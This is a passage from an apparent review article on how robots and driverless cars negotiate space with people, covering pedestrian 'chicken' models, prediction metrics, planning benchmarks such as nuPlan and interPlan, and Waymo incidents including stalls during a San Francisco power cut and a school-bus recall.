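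The task probably also mattered. Diners wanted to get past the robot, and a small step to the side was enough. The tower builders often wanted the same spot as the robot, so making room meant leaving their work. They also spent 17 minutes with their robot, long enough to learn that most versions would avoid them, while a diner crossed the cafeteria robot's path for a few seconds. Regular diners may have met it many times over three months, though. The cafeteria robot had a human-sized torso and a sun hat, which made it harder to overlook than a slim robot among tables.

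The two results are less contradictory than they look. Trautman and colleagues counted emergency stops and did not measure who had moved aside. A joint planner can prevent many such stops even if people do only a fifth of the avoiding, as long as they do it where the robot has no other way through. The laboratory averages don't show how people behave at such moments, but they are evidence against a fixed assumption, like CoHAN's, that people and robots share the avoiding equally.

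### Learning that the machine will stop

People's cooperation may also decline as they get to know a machine. Economists describe the situation with the game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crossing, the players are a pedestrian and a car. Suppose waiting costs either of them 3 seconds and a collision costs each the equivalent of $C$ seconds. The payoffs, with the pedestrian's first, are:

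| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | $-C,\ -C$ | $0,\ -3$ |
| Pedestrian yields | $-3,\ 0$ | $-3,\ -3$ |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the car fails to yield with probability $q$, stepping out costs the pedestrian an average of $qC$ seconds and waiting costs 3. It therefore pays to step out whenever

$$q < \frac{3}{C}.$$

If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds (about 12 days), the pedestrian should stay on the kerb when the chance that the car won't stop is more than three in a million. With human drivers the chance is that high because some of them are drunk or looking at a phone. A car that always yields has $q = 0$, so a pedestrian who is sure of this should step out every time.

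In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used this argument to predict that pedestrians could act with impunity around automated cars, which would then be slow in city traffic. Millard-Ball's earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds that the car must have enough distance to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements or by giving more streets to pedestrians, and Millard-Ball seems to prefer the second.

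A car that freezes for this reason may have a perfect model of people. It correctly predicts that the pedestrian will step out, and it stops. Conditional prediction as planners now use it doesn't help much either, because it forecasts how people will respond to one plan over the next few seconds. Millard-Ball argues that people respond to what they have learned about such cars over weeks or months.

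Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a way for the car to make progress, called Sequential Chicken. The model divides each party's path into squares. On every turn, both move either one square (slow) or two (fast), and they collide if both are at the crossing point or one square short of it at the same time. If the car is $y$ squares away and the pedestrian $x$, the value of the situation is that of a small game whose outcomes are the next situations:

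$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of}\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

A program solves this by working backwards from the crossing point. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they collide on this turn. If both go slow, they will be two squares away, where every choice leads to a collision on the next turn. They avoid a collision only if one goes fast and the other goes slow, and since they choose at the same moment, each slows down with a probability of about one half. Each is less likely to slow down at greater distances, because the other still has time to give way, and becomes more likely to as they approach.

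A car that follows this strategy almost always avoids a collision, but there is a small chance that neither the car nor the pedestrian gives way. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) argue that pedestrians yield only because of this chance. They call it unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally, and suggest that the car instead make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 metres.

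By the formula above, if a close pass is as unpleasant as losing 10 seconds, the car would have to pass close to at least 30% of the pedestrians who step out to make a 3-second wait worthwhile for them. A milder threat would have to be carried out more often. The car would be intruding on purpose to avoid freezing, and a pedestrian could not tell this from a malfunction.

### A test with a real vehicle

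In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle that used Sequential Chicken to choose its speed. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. Participants knew that an experimenter riding in the vehicle could cut its power, and that a crossing would count as failed if the experimenter had to step in.

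Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The rate on a street would likely differ, because the experimenter kept the contests close by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and farther back after each loss. The pattern of yielding is more informative. People became steadily more likely to yield between four metres and one metre from the crossing point, as the model predicts. Within the last metre, nearly everyone yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

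The behaviour fitted best if pedestrians considered a collision only as bad as losing 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox had programmed the vehicle with a value of 100. A collision was unlikely and not very frightening, because the vehicle moved slowly and someone was ready to cut the power. The 3 seconds may also reflect how much people dislike an uncomfortably close pass. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory. Participants in virtual reality, who could see a car hit them, treated a collision as far worse. Estimates from safe experiments are therefore a poor guide to how bold people will be in traffic.

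The experimenter had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All three participants said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Such cases were rare, but they are clear examples of the behavior Millard-Ball described, in which people push ahead because they are sure the vehicle will stop. The experiment can't show whether people grow bolder with practice, because it did not include a vehicle that always yields and the published analysis does not compare early crossings with late ones.

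Other evidence for the argument comes mainly from surveys and games. *Wait or cross?* (2026), on automated lorries, reviews an Australian survey in which the 493 respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross. Both surveys asked about intentions. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but took advantage of them more often, and felt guilty only about exploiting humans.

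There is also evidence that people give way when a machine doesn't. Probst and colleagues cite studies of robots in public places in which people often did most of the avoiding because the robots were bad at it. This fits the game of chicken, in which a player who can't swerve usually gets to go first, and the tower-building study, in which the robot that ignored people made the fastest progress. If people do less of the avoiding when a robot does more, the people around a robot that readily gives way will always seem unwilling to do so themselves.

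### What people say they prefer

Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2025), in *Look Further*, cite an online survey by Tsui and others in which people watched videos of robots passing someone. The viewers rated stopping as the most polite behaviour and the one they trusted most.

Shiba and colleagues got a different result when people met a robot in person. In their study for Toyota, 42 employees walked down a mock residential hallway towards a delivery robot moving at 0.4 metres per second. The robot either kept a constant speed, slowed down within 1.2 metres of them, stopped at that distance, or moved from the middle of the hallway to the side when they were still 8 metres away. Participants rated the early move to the side as safer and smoother than the other three behaviours. They also rated it as more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than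 stopping. In a pilot study with ten people, stopping had received the lowest ratings.

Viewers of a video don't have to work out what a stationary robot will do next, or squeeze past it. One participant in the hallway disliked the robot stopping because "it also kind of stops me". But the early move also took the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the other behaviours did, which gave people more room and may account for some of its higher ratings. At blind corners, where the robot could not react early, participants had no clear favourite.

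A few participants preferred the robot to carry on normally while they gave way themselves. Another behaved so provocatively towards it that Shiba and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Excluding that person is reasonable in a study of comfort, but one such person in 42 would be enough to hold up a robot in a busy building several times an hour.

Politeness ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a robot can get through a crowd, because they can be high for a robot that has frozen. Moving aside early is a better compromise where there is room, since it makes the robot's intention clear and leaves people little to do. But a crowded corridor has neither the 8 metres nor the free space along the wall that this requires.

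### An experiment that could settle the question

No study so far has put a robot where it needs people's help and kept it there long enough for them to learn how it behaves. A suitable test would run for several months, with members of the public who have not been briefed, in a busy passage so narrow that the robot can get through only if someone moves or waits. Everyone in the passage is heading for one end or the other, so observers could interpret a turn towards the robot more easily than in a room full of tables, and could count people who wait as well as those who step aside.

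In some buildings the robot would stop as soon as anyone came near. In others it would keep going until the last point where it could still stop safely, which at walking speed is well under a metre from the person. Each version needs its own buildings, because people who have met one would bring their expectations to the other. Within each building, the researchers could vary the robot's speed and fit it with a small or a large body. On some days, a person pushing a cart of the same width should take its place, to show how much room people make for each other.

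If people make less room for the robot over the months, but only in the buildings where it always stops early, Millard-Ball's argument applies to robots too, and any forecast of cooperation will become outdated as people learn. If they make room for the cart from the first day but not for a robot of the same size, the problem is how people see robots. If they make room for both throughout, the low scores in Michigan and Toulouse probably came from the spare floor space and the towers, and there would be a strong case for joint prediction in the narrow places where robots now freeze.

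## Do better predictions make better navigation? The benchmark evidence

Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Stratton and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts helped a robot get across a room. But at most three people shared the room with either robot, so the robots rarely had much to negotiate. Driving researchers can repeat the comparison in hundreds of situations using public benchmarks, which score how any planner drives in simulated traffic. On those benchmarks, the range of manoeuvres a planner considers has mattered far more than the quality of its forecasts, with lane changes in traffic the main exception.

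### What an average error leaves out

Average displacement error (ADE) doesn't measure the direction of an error, which can determine where the robot goes. Suppose a person half a metre wide walks down the 3-metre corridor with their centre 1.2 metres from the left wall, and the robot again needs 1.1 metres. The robot fits in the 1.55-metre gap on the right but not in the 0.95-metre gap on the left. One forecast puts the person half a metre too far left and another puts them half a metre too far right, so both have an ADE of 0.5 metres. With the first, the robot correctly passes on the right. With the second, the gaps appear to be 1.45 metres on the left and 1.05 on the right, so the robot goes left, where it doesn't fit.

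With several people there is a further problem. Many predictors generate a number of possible futures, often 20, and researchers score only the best one. The usual method picks the best future separately for each person. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, recommend picking one future for everybody, which gives the joint average displacement error (JADE). If $e_i^{(k)}(t)$ is the distance between person $i$'s actual position and their position in future $k$, then

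$$\mathrm{ADE}_K = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_i^{(k)}(t), \qquad \mathrm{JADE}_K = \frac{1}{NT}\min_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_i^{(k)}(t).$$

The only difference is the order of the minimum and the sum over people. The paper writes the distances as squared but reports the results in metres.

That order matters in the corridor. Two people walking abreast each step 0.3 metres outward, opening a 1.1-metre gap between them. Suppose the predictor gives two possible futures, one in which both step left and one in which both step right. The first is correct for the person on the left and the second for the person on the right, so the ADE is zero. But the widest gap in either future is 1.05 metres, so the robot stops. The JADE is 0.3 metres, because each future places one person correctly and the other 0.6 metres out of place.

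Weng and colleagues rescored seven networks on recordings of pedestrians in five scenes and found that the joint error (JADE) was often about twice the usual error (ADE). The ranking of the networks also changed. MemoNet had the lowest ADE, at 0.22 metres, but came third on JADE, at 0.43 metres. In the busiest scene, with about 26 people at a time, its ADE was 0.24 metres and its JADE was 0.69 metres. The forecasts also contained collisions that people avoid. AgentFormer had the lowest JADE, but by one count 6.3% of the people in its forecasts ran into someone, compared with 0.5% in the recordings.

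When Weng and colleagues trained AgentFormer to reduce the joint error as well, its JADE fell by 7% and its collisions by about a seventh, but its ADE rose slightly. Anyone choosing between the two versions by ADE would have kept the one that was worse at predicting how people move together. But JADE, like ADE, ignores the direction of an error.

### Accuracy on recordings and accuracy while driving

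*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether forecasting error predicts how well a car drives. The study compared eight forecasting methods, from constant velocity to large neural networks, in a simulator with dense, unruly traffic of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each method supplied forecasts to two planners, a simple one that looks only a moment ahead and one that plans under uncertainty and allows for other road users' reactions. For each method and experiment, the car drove 50 routes of 50 metres and received a combined score for safety, speed and smoothness.

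ADE on recorded traffic from the simulator did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, methods with larger errors tended to drive better. Tran and colleagues then measured the error again while each method was guiding the car. This "dynamic" ADE tracked driving performance much more closely, and they calculate that the change of measurement accounts for 77% of the mismatch for the simple planner and 70% for the more sophisticated one. A recording leaves out how the forecast affects the car's driving and, in turn, what everyone else does.

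The published figures imply correlations of roughly −0.8 and −0.5 between dynamic error and driving performance. With only eight methods, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. Driving performance may also affect prediction error, since other road users are probably easier to predict around a car that drives smoothly.

Computation speed also mattered. In real time, constant velocity had the highest driving score, 0.75 out of 1, while a neural network called HiVT scored 0.62. When the researchers slowed the simulation to a thirtieth of real time, HiVT's score rose to 0.75, but the best score was 0.78, from constant acceleration, a method nearly as crude as constant velocity. Faster computers would therefore remove the networks' speed disadvantage, but this test gives no reason to expect the networks to outperform the simple methods.

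### How nuPlan and interPlan keep score

Most recent comparisons of driving planners use nuPlan, the benchmark on which PDM-Closed made its name. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each closed-loop test starts from a recorded situation and lets the planner drive one of the cars. The score for a scenario is

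$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover collisions for which the car is at fault, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. A serious failure on any of them reduces the whole score to zero. The weighted average covers time to a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car with full marks for everything except progress, where it gets half, scores $(5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16$, or 84 out of 100. Moderate freezing therefore lowers the score only a little, and moderate intrusion may not lower it at all, since the score doesn't include the inconvenience to a driver who brakes in good time.

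In nuPlan's non-reactive tests, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In its reactive tests, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which adjusts each car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider them uncooperative and hard to model. So nuPlan can't show whether a car would freeze in front of pedestrians who would have let it through.

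Val14, the most commonly used selection of nuPlan scenarios, rarely requires negotiation with other road users. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and found no interactive lane changes among them. In 20 of the 51, the simulation was faulty, for example starting the car off the road. In eight more, the simulated drivers did something unrealistic, such as running a red light.

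The same paper introduced interPlan to fill this gap. It modifies nuPlan scenes to create 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types: roadworks, accident sites, pedestrians stepping into the road, squeezing past a parked car, overtaking one through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. In the lane-change scenarios, some drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, while others react only once it has merged completely. Even in the heavy traffic, cars are placed up to 33 metres apart, much farther than in Isele's merges.

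InterPlan's scoring has its own weakness, because a planner that doesn't attempt a manoeuvre can outscore one that attempts it and sometimes intrudes. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so it never reached the goal lane, yet it scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. A version of IDM with a rule for changing lanes reached the goal lane in 52% of cases but collided in 20%, in part because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. It scored only 21 in medium traffic.

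### The scores side by side

The table below gives planners' scores in reactive traffic, from 0 to 100. GameFormer predicts everyone else's path together with its own, and DTPP makes a forecast for each branch of a tree of possible plans. BIBeR treats driving as a game in which the car and the other drivers repeatedly adjust to one another, and BIBeR-CV first filters its plans using constant-velocity forecasts. TerraZero learned to drive by playing against copies of itself and makes no explicit forecast. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPDM, which adds lane changes to PDM-Closed's list of manoeuvres and keeps the constant-velocity forecasts.

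| Planner | Forecast of other road users | Common scenes (Val14) | Hard scenes (Test14-hard) | Rare scenes (interPlan) | Lane changes (part of interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, lane following | None | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31 | 61 |
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 61.6 |
| SPDM | Constant velocity | 91.6 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GameFormer | Learned, joint | 79.8 | 67.1 | 21.3 | 30.5 |
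| DTPP | Learned, conditional | 66.1 | 63.7 | 30.3 | 67.9 |
| BIBeR | Learned, game-based | 89.8 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 81.2 |
| BIBeR-CV | Constant velocity, then learned | 92.8 | 83.0 | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| INTERACT | Learned, conditional | 93.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 89.1 |
| TerraZero | None explicit | 94.2 | – | 70.9 | – |

Most of these figures come from the September 2026 paper on INTERACT, the planner that makes one forecast for each group of similar plans. The IDM figures come from *MDG* (2025), *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and the interPlan paper. Small differences between papers mean little. DTPP's interPlan score, for instance, is 25 in one paper, 30 in another and 37 in a third.

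For years, planners with constant-velocity forecasts beat those with learned ones. GameFormer and DTPP did worse than PDM-Closed, which uses constant-velocity forecasts, on common scenes, hard scenes and interPlan as a whole. INTERACT beats PDM-Closed on all three, but by only one point on common scenes. Its ten-point lead on hard scenes overstates its advantage, because Test14-hard is made up of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had scored lowest.

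The paper's claim to a new state of the art on interPlan also needs qualifying. On the 80 scenarios, INTERACT scores below TerraZero, BIBeR-CV and SPDM, and the paper's comparison omits SPDM. If the overall score of 58.3 includes its 89.1 in the 30 lane changes, INTERACT averaged only about 40 in the other 50 scenarios, compared with about 45 for BIBeR-CV. But on a larger set of 335 interPlan scenarios, INTERACT beat TerraZero by 79.1 to 71.3, so the choice of scenarios has a large effect on the ranking.

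### What the forecasts contribute to INTERACT

Distelzweig and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of INTERACT at a time, which is more informative than comparing planners that differ in many ways. The table shows how much each removal or replacement changed the score.

| Change to INTERACT | Hard scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecasts | −1.24 | −3.79 |
| Learned forecasts that ignore the car's plan | +0.14 | −4.36 |
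| No anchors (the five starting manoeuvres) | −13.35 | −12.19 |
| No refinement of the anchors | −2.92 | −4.95 |
| Stepwise scoring of plans instead of continuous | −2.19 | −3.07 |

With constant-velocity forecasts, INTERACT would still score about 84 on hard scenes and 85 in lane changes, higher than any other planner in the comparison with a published score on those sets. INTERACT leads PDM-Closed by more than 27 points in lane changes, but less than 4 of those points come from conditional prediction. Most of the rest probably comes from being able to change lanes at all.

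The losses in lane changes are what one would expect from the independence assumption. With learned forecasts that ignored the car's plan, the car came no closer to collisions, but its progress score fell by 6 points, which is a mild form of freezing. With constant-velocity forecasts, the car lost 2 points for progress and 3.33 points for time to a possible collision. The 3.33 points correspond to one of the 30 scenarios, so this difference needs a larger test.

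INTERACT therefore overturns the old result, but narrowly. When the car has to move into a lane that other drivers are using, forecasting their response to each manoeuvre helps. In hard but less interactive scenes, a learned forecast helps slightly and doesn't need to depend on the car's plan. Simple forecasts still help even in BIBeR, a planner that models reactions. Filtering its plans with constant-velocity forecasts raised its score by two to four points on every set.

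### Perfect forecasts, imperfect planners

If poor forecasts were holding planners back, perfect ones should help a lot. Distelzweig and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving several existing planners the true future movements of nearby road users. In reactive tests, they computed how the simulated drivers would respond to the car's plan and supplied that as the forecast.

Perfect forecasts made little difference to most of the planners on common scenes. PDM-Closed, which was tested only on recorded traffic, improved from 92.8 to 93.8 with perfect forecasts and fell to 41 when everyone's future was masked out. A rough forecast therefore helped it a great deal, and perfecting that forecast added little. Dauner and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they removed the forecast, so the size of the drop seems to depend on what the planner assumes instead.

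DTPP's score on interPlan fell from 37 to 25 with perfect forecasts, even though it had fewer collisions and near misses. It must have lost points elsewhere, perhaps by making less progress. A likely reason is that DTPP learned to weigh risks using its own imperfect forecasts, and those weights don't suit accurate ones. The experiment shows that these planners can't use better forecasts, but it doesn't rule out that a planner designed for accurate forecasts could.

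Adding manoeuvres had a much larger effect. Giving PDM-Closed 60 candidate plans instead of 15, all still following the current lane, raised its interPlan score by only a point. SPDM, whose 60 plans included lane changes, scored 63.7. Both planners used constant-velocity forecasts throughout.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides evidence that better predictions can help. In its experiments, reading the predictions inside driving networks and replacing incorrect ones with correct ones often returned the plans to a safe course, with fewer collisions in the networks' internal representation of the scene. In near-collisions, the networks had also registered the dangerous vehicle too late. The two studies are compatible because correcting the forecast of one dangerous car at the right moment can make a plan safe, while greater accuracy about everyone nearby mostly concerns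 cars that were never in the way.

### Changing the simulated drivers

A planner's score also depends on who else is on the simulated road. IDM drivers keep to the centre of their lane and don't react to a car in the next lane, even where the two lanes merge. Peng, Yao and colleagues therefore replaced the most relevant ones with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The scores on hard scenes changed considerably:

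| Planner | IDM drivers | Learned drivers |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF, a network that imitates human drivers | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, another learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver's own path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Among IDM drivers, PDM-Closed scored higher than the path the human driver had taken. This reflects the simulated traffic more than the human's driving, because the human was responding to different drivers. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simplicity of IDM traffic, which is plausible because PDM-Closed uses the same formula to choose its own speed. But the new drivers have a bias too. They learned from human driving, as PlanTF did, so a planner that imitates people is tested in traffic similar to what it was trained on.

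PlanTF's scores on common scenes show the same pattern. According to *MDG*, it scored 84 among recorded cars and 77 among IDM drivers, while PDM-Closed scored about 92 with both. *CaRL* (2025) reports the same difficulty for imitation-trained planners in general. INTERACT's published scores all come from IDM traffic or variants of it. Its lead in lane changes might grow among more realistic drivers, because its predictor also learned from recordings, but nobody has published that test.

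### Recorded crowds and simulated crowds

Benchmarks for robots among pedestrians also use either recorded or simulated people. Trautman and Patel's 2020 evaluation used the busiest part of the ETH recordings, a standard set of pedestrian videos from Zurich. As in Trautman's first experiment, a simulated robot took the place of one pedestrian and had to reach the same destination. Of the 242 runs, 181 covered about 10 metres and 61 covered a pedestrian's whole path.

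Each run produced two separate measurements. A run was unsafe if the robot came within 21 centimetres of someone, the closest that any two pedestrians had passed each other. A run contained a detour if the robot's path was more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's. The first figure is a measure of intrusion and the second of freezing. In the 181 shorter runs:

| Planner | Unsafe runs | Runs with a detour | Longest path, relative to the pedestrian's |
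|---|---|---|---|
| Trautman and Patel's joint planner | 5% | 1% | 1.3 times |
| The same planner with linear forecasts | 8% | 8% | 1.5 times |
| Dynamic window approach | 24% | 48% | 4.1 times |
| SARL, a learned policy | 17% | 1% | 1.5 times |

The dynamic window approach, which reacts only to current positions, had both problems. The joint planner did slightly better on safety and clearly better on detours when it had more detailed forecasts of each person, so better prediction did help here. But Trautman and Patel designed that planner, and they discarded 112 of the 293 shorter runs they had identified, citing calibration reasons.

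The designers of SARL (socially aware reinforcement learning) reported no collisions in their own simulator, but 17% of its runs among recorded people were unsafe. The figure for the 61 longer runs is 25%, but those runs may not be comparable because SARL's average path there is 9 metres, compared with 26 for the pedestrians. Trautman and Patel attribute the unsafe runs to training with simulated people who move aside too readily. One version of their own planner also had no collisions in a simulator but was unsafe in 17% of the shorter recorded runs.

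They also trained SARL in four other simulated settings to see if it would improve. After training in a corridor with 15 people, it made detours in 71% of runs, and one path was almost 24 times as long as the pedestrian's. Reducing the training crowd to five people in the same corridor was enough to change its failures from freezing to intrusion, and 21% of its runs were unsafe.

Recordings have the opposite bias. Suppose the robot crosses half a second ahead of someone who would have slowed down a little. A simulated person who always gives way will slow down, and the benchmark counts a success, but a recorded person keeps walking, and it counts an unsafe run. A planner that relies on cooperation will therefore look too good in the simulation and too bad on the recordings. SARL's true rate of unsafe runs among real people is probably between 0% and 17%, too wide a range to decide whether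 to use it.

Trautman and Patel sensibly conclude from this that a test on recordings can't confirm that a planner will work among people, but can rule out one that probably won't. It can still miss bad planners, because a robot that follows roughly the same route as the pedestrian it replaces benefits from the room other people made for that pedestrian.

SocNavBench, which Biswas and colleagues introduced in 2021, standardizes this kind of test. It reports collisions, closeness to people, path length and time-outs separately, so users can distinguish a robot that freezes from one that intrudes. Its pedestrians are replayed, so they still don't react to the robot. Francis and colleagues' broader 2023 guidelines for evaluating social navigation set out eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and proactivity. Intrusion violates the first three of these and freezing violates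 the last, so a single overall score would hide the trade-off between them.

### What a decisive benchmark would need

To settle whether better forecasts improve navigation, a benchmark would need situations in which no gap opens unless somebody yields. It would also need matching situations in which waiting is the right choice, because otherwise planners that always push ahead would score well. Trained human drivers or robot operators could attempt every scenario to establish which kind it is. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) takes a step toward such a benchmark with InterPlan-LongTail, a fixed set of 80 rare and dangerous driving scenarios from which a planner can still recover.

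The simulated people should differ in how readily they yield, and the planner should get no advance information about who will. Researchers could repeat the test with the share of people willing to make room ranging from 10% to 90%. If conditional prediction performed better across that range, its advantage would not depend on an assumption about how many people yield. If it performed better only when most people were willing to yield, engineers would have to measure how people behave in a particular place before using it there.

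Freezing and intrusion need separate scores. The benchmark could score freezing by the time lost compared with the human operators, and intrusion by how hard others had to brake or swerve, perhaps using Wenzel and Probst's responsibility measure, which shows who did the avoiding.

Finally, the comparison should change only the planner's forecast, as INTERACT's ablations did, but with many more runs. To reliably detect a drop in collisions from 5% of runs to 2%, researchers would need nearly 600 runs with each forecast, but the lane-change test that currently provides the best evidence for conditional prediction has 30 runs.

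## What driverless taxi fleets show

Failures too rare to measure in 30 simulated lane changes turn up regularly in a large taxi fleet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, it noted that the cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

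It is hard to tell why a car in a driverless fleet has stopped, because nobody changes the forecast while holding everything else constant, and different causes look the same from the pavement. A car standing at a junction may be freezing, which means its planner has rated every way forward as unsafe. It may also have failed to recognise a dead traffic light, or be waiting for a remote worker to answer a question. The best evidence about causes comes from recall filings, in which a manufacturer has to describe a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update.

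### Cars that stopped

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog of requests for confirmation, rather than to planners finding no safe way forward. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came at once that some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

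Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, cars hardly wait, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes. Some will be blocking junctions, which makes the traffic harder for other cars to handle and may lead to more requests.

The immediate cause was therefore a wait for help. A weak model of human drivers may have contributed, since drivers at a four-way stop often settle who goes first by edging forward and watching each other. Better forecasts would have shortened the queue if the cars asked for help because they couldn't predict this behavior, but not if they asked because a dark signal was unusual in itself.

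Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car independently. This resembles the independence assumption but is easier to fix, because Waymo controls all the cars and doesn't have to predict whether they will make room for each other.

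Stalls also affect the emergency services. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. San Francisco officials told CNN that police are frequently called out to stalled robotaxis, and city leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. These accounts are good evidence of obstruction but poor evidence of its cause, because a car at an emergency scene could stall for several reasons at once: people move in unusual ways, vehicles stand across lanes and officers give hand signals.

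California emergency officials can now send a company an electronic order for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars then don't have to infer what the crews want, but a car will still be stuck if its planner can't find a way out.

Some stops are correct but still delay people. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video in which a man repeatedly jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, another driverless taxi, trying to provoke a reaction. The car stopped each time, as the game of chicken would predict, and a driver got stuck behind it.

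### Cars that passed school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives an unusually precise explanation.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

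A wrong model of people clearly contributed to this intrusion, but the error seems opposite to the independence assumption. A forecast that left out the car's influence would have correctly predicted that the bus would stand still whatever the car did. The new forecast apparently exaggerated that influence by treating the bus as if the car were holding it up. Joint and conditional prediction carry this risk because a model that includes people's responses to the machine can also predict responses that don't occur.

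Besides making a wrong forecast, the software ranked getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped for its flashing red lights. A car should stay put while the lights are flashing even if it really is in the way. Waymo's fix corrected the ranking, which is sensible because it should keep the car still even when the forecast is wrong, much as Isele's merging planner stays safe when a driver unexpectedly refuses to yield.

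Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to its cars illegally passing school buses, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It also reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

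A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases from January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

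The later incidents may have had a different cause, or the new ranking may not have covered every situation. So the faulty forecast in the filing explains some of the violations but may not explain all 25.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Intrusion, in the sense used so far, requires a wrong expectation about people. In the freeway incidents, the cars drove into places where people were working, but most of the published causes do not involve such an expectation.

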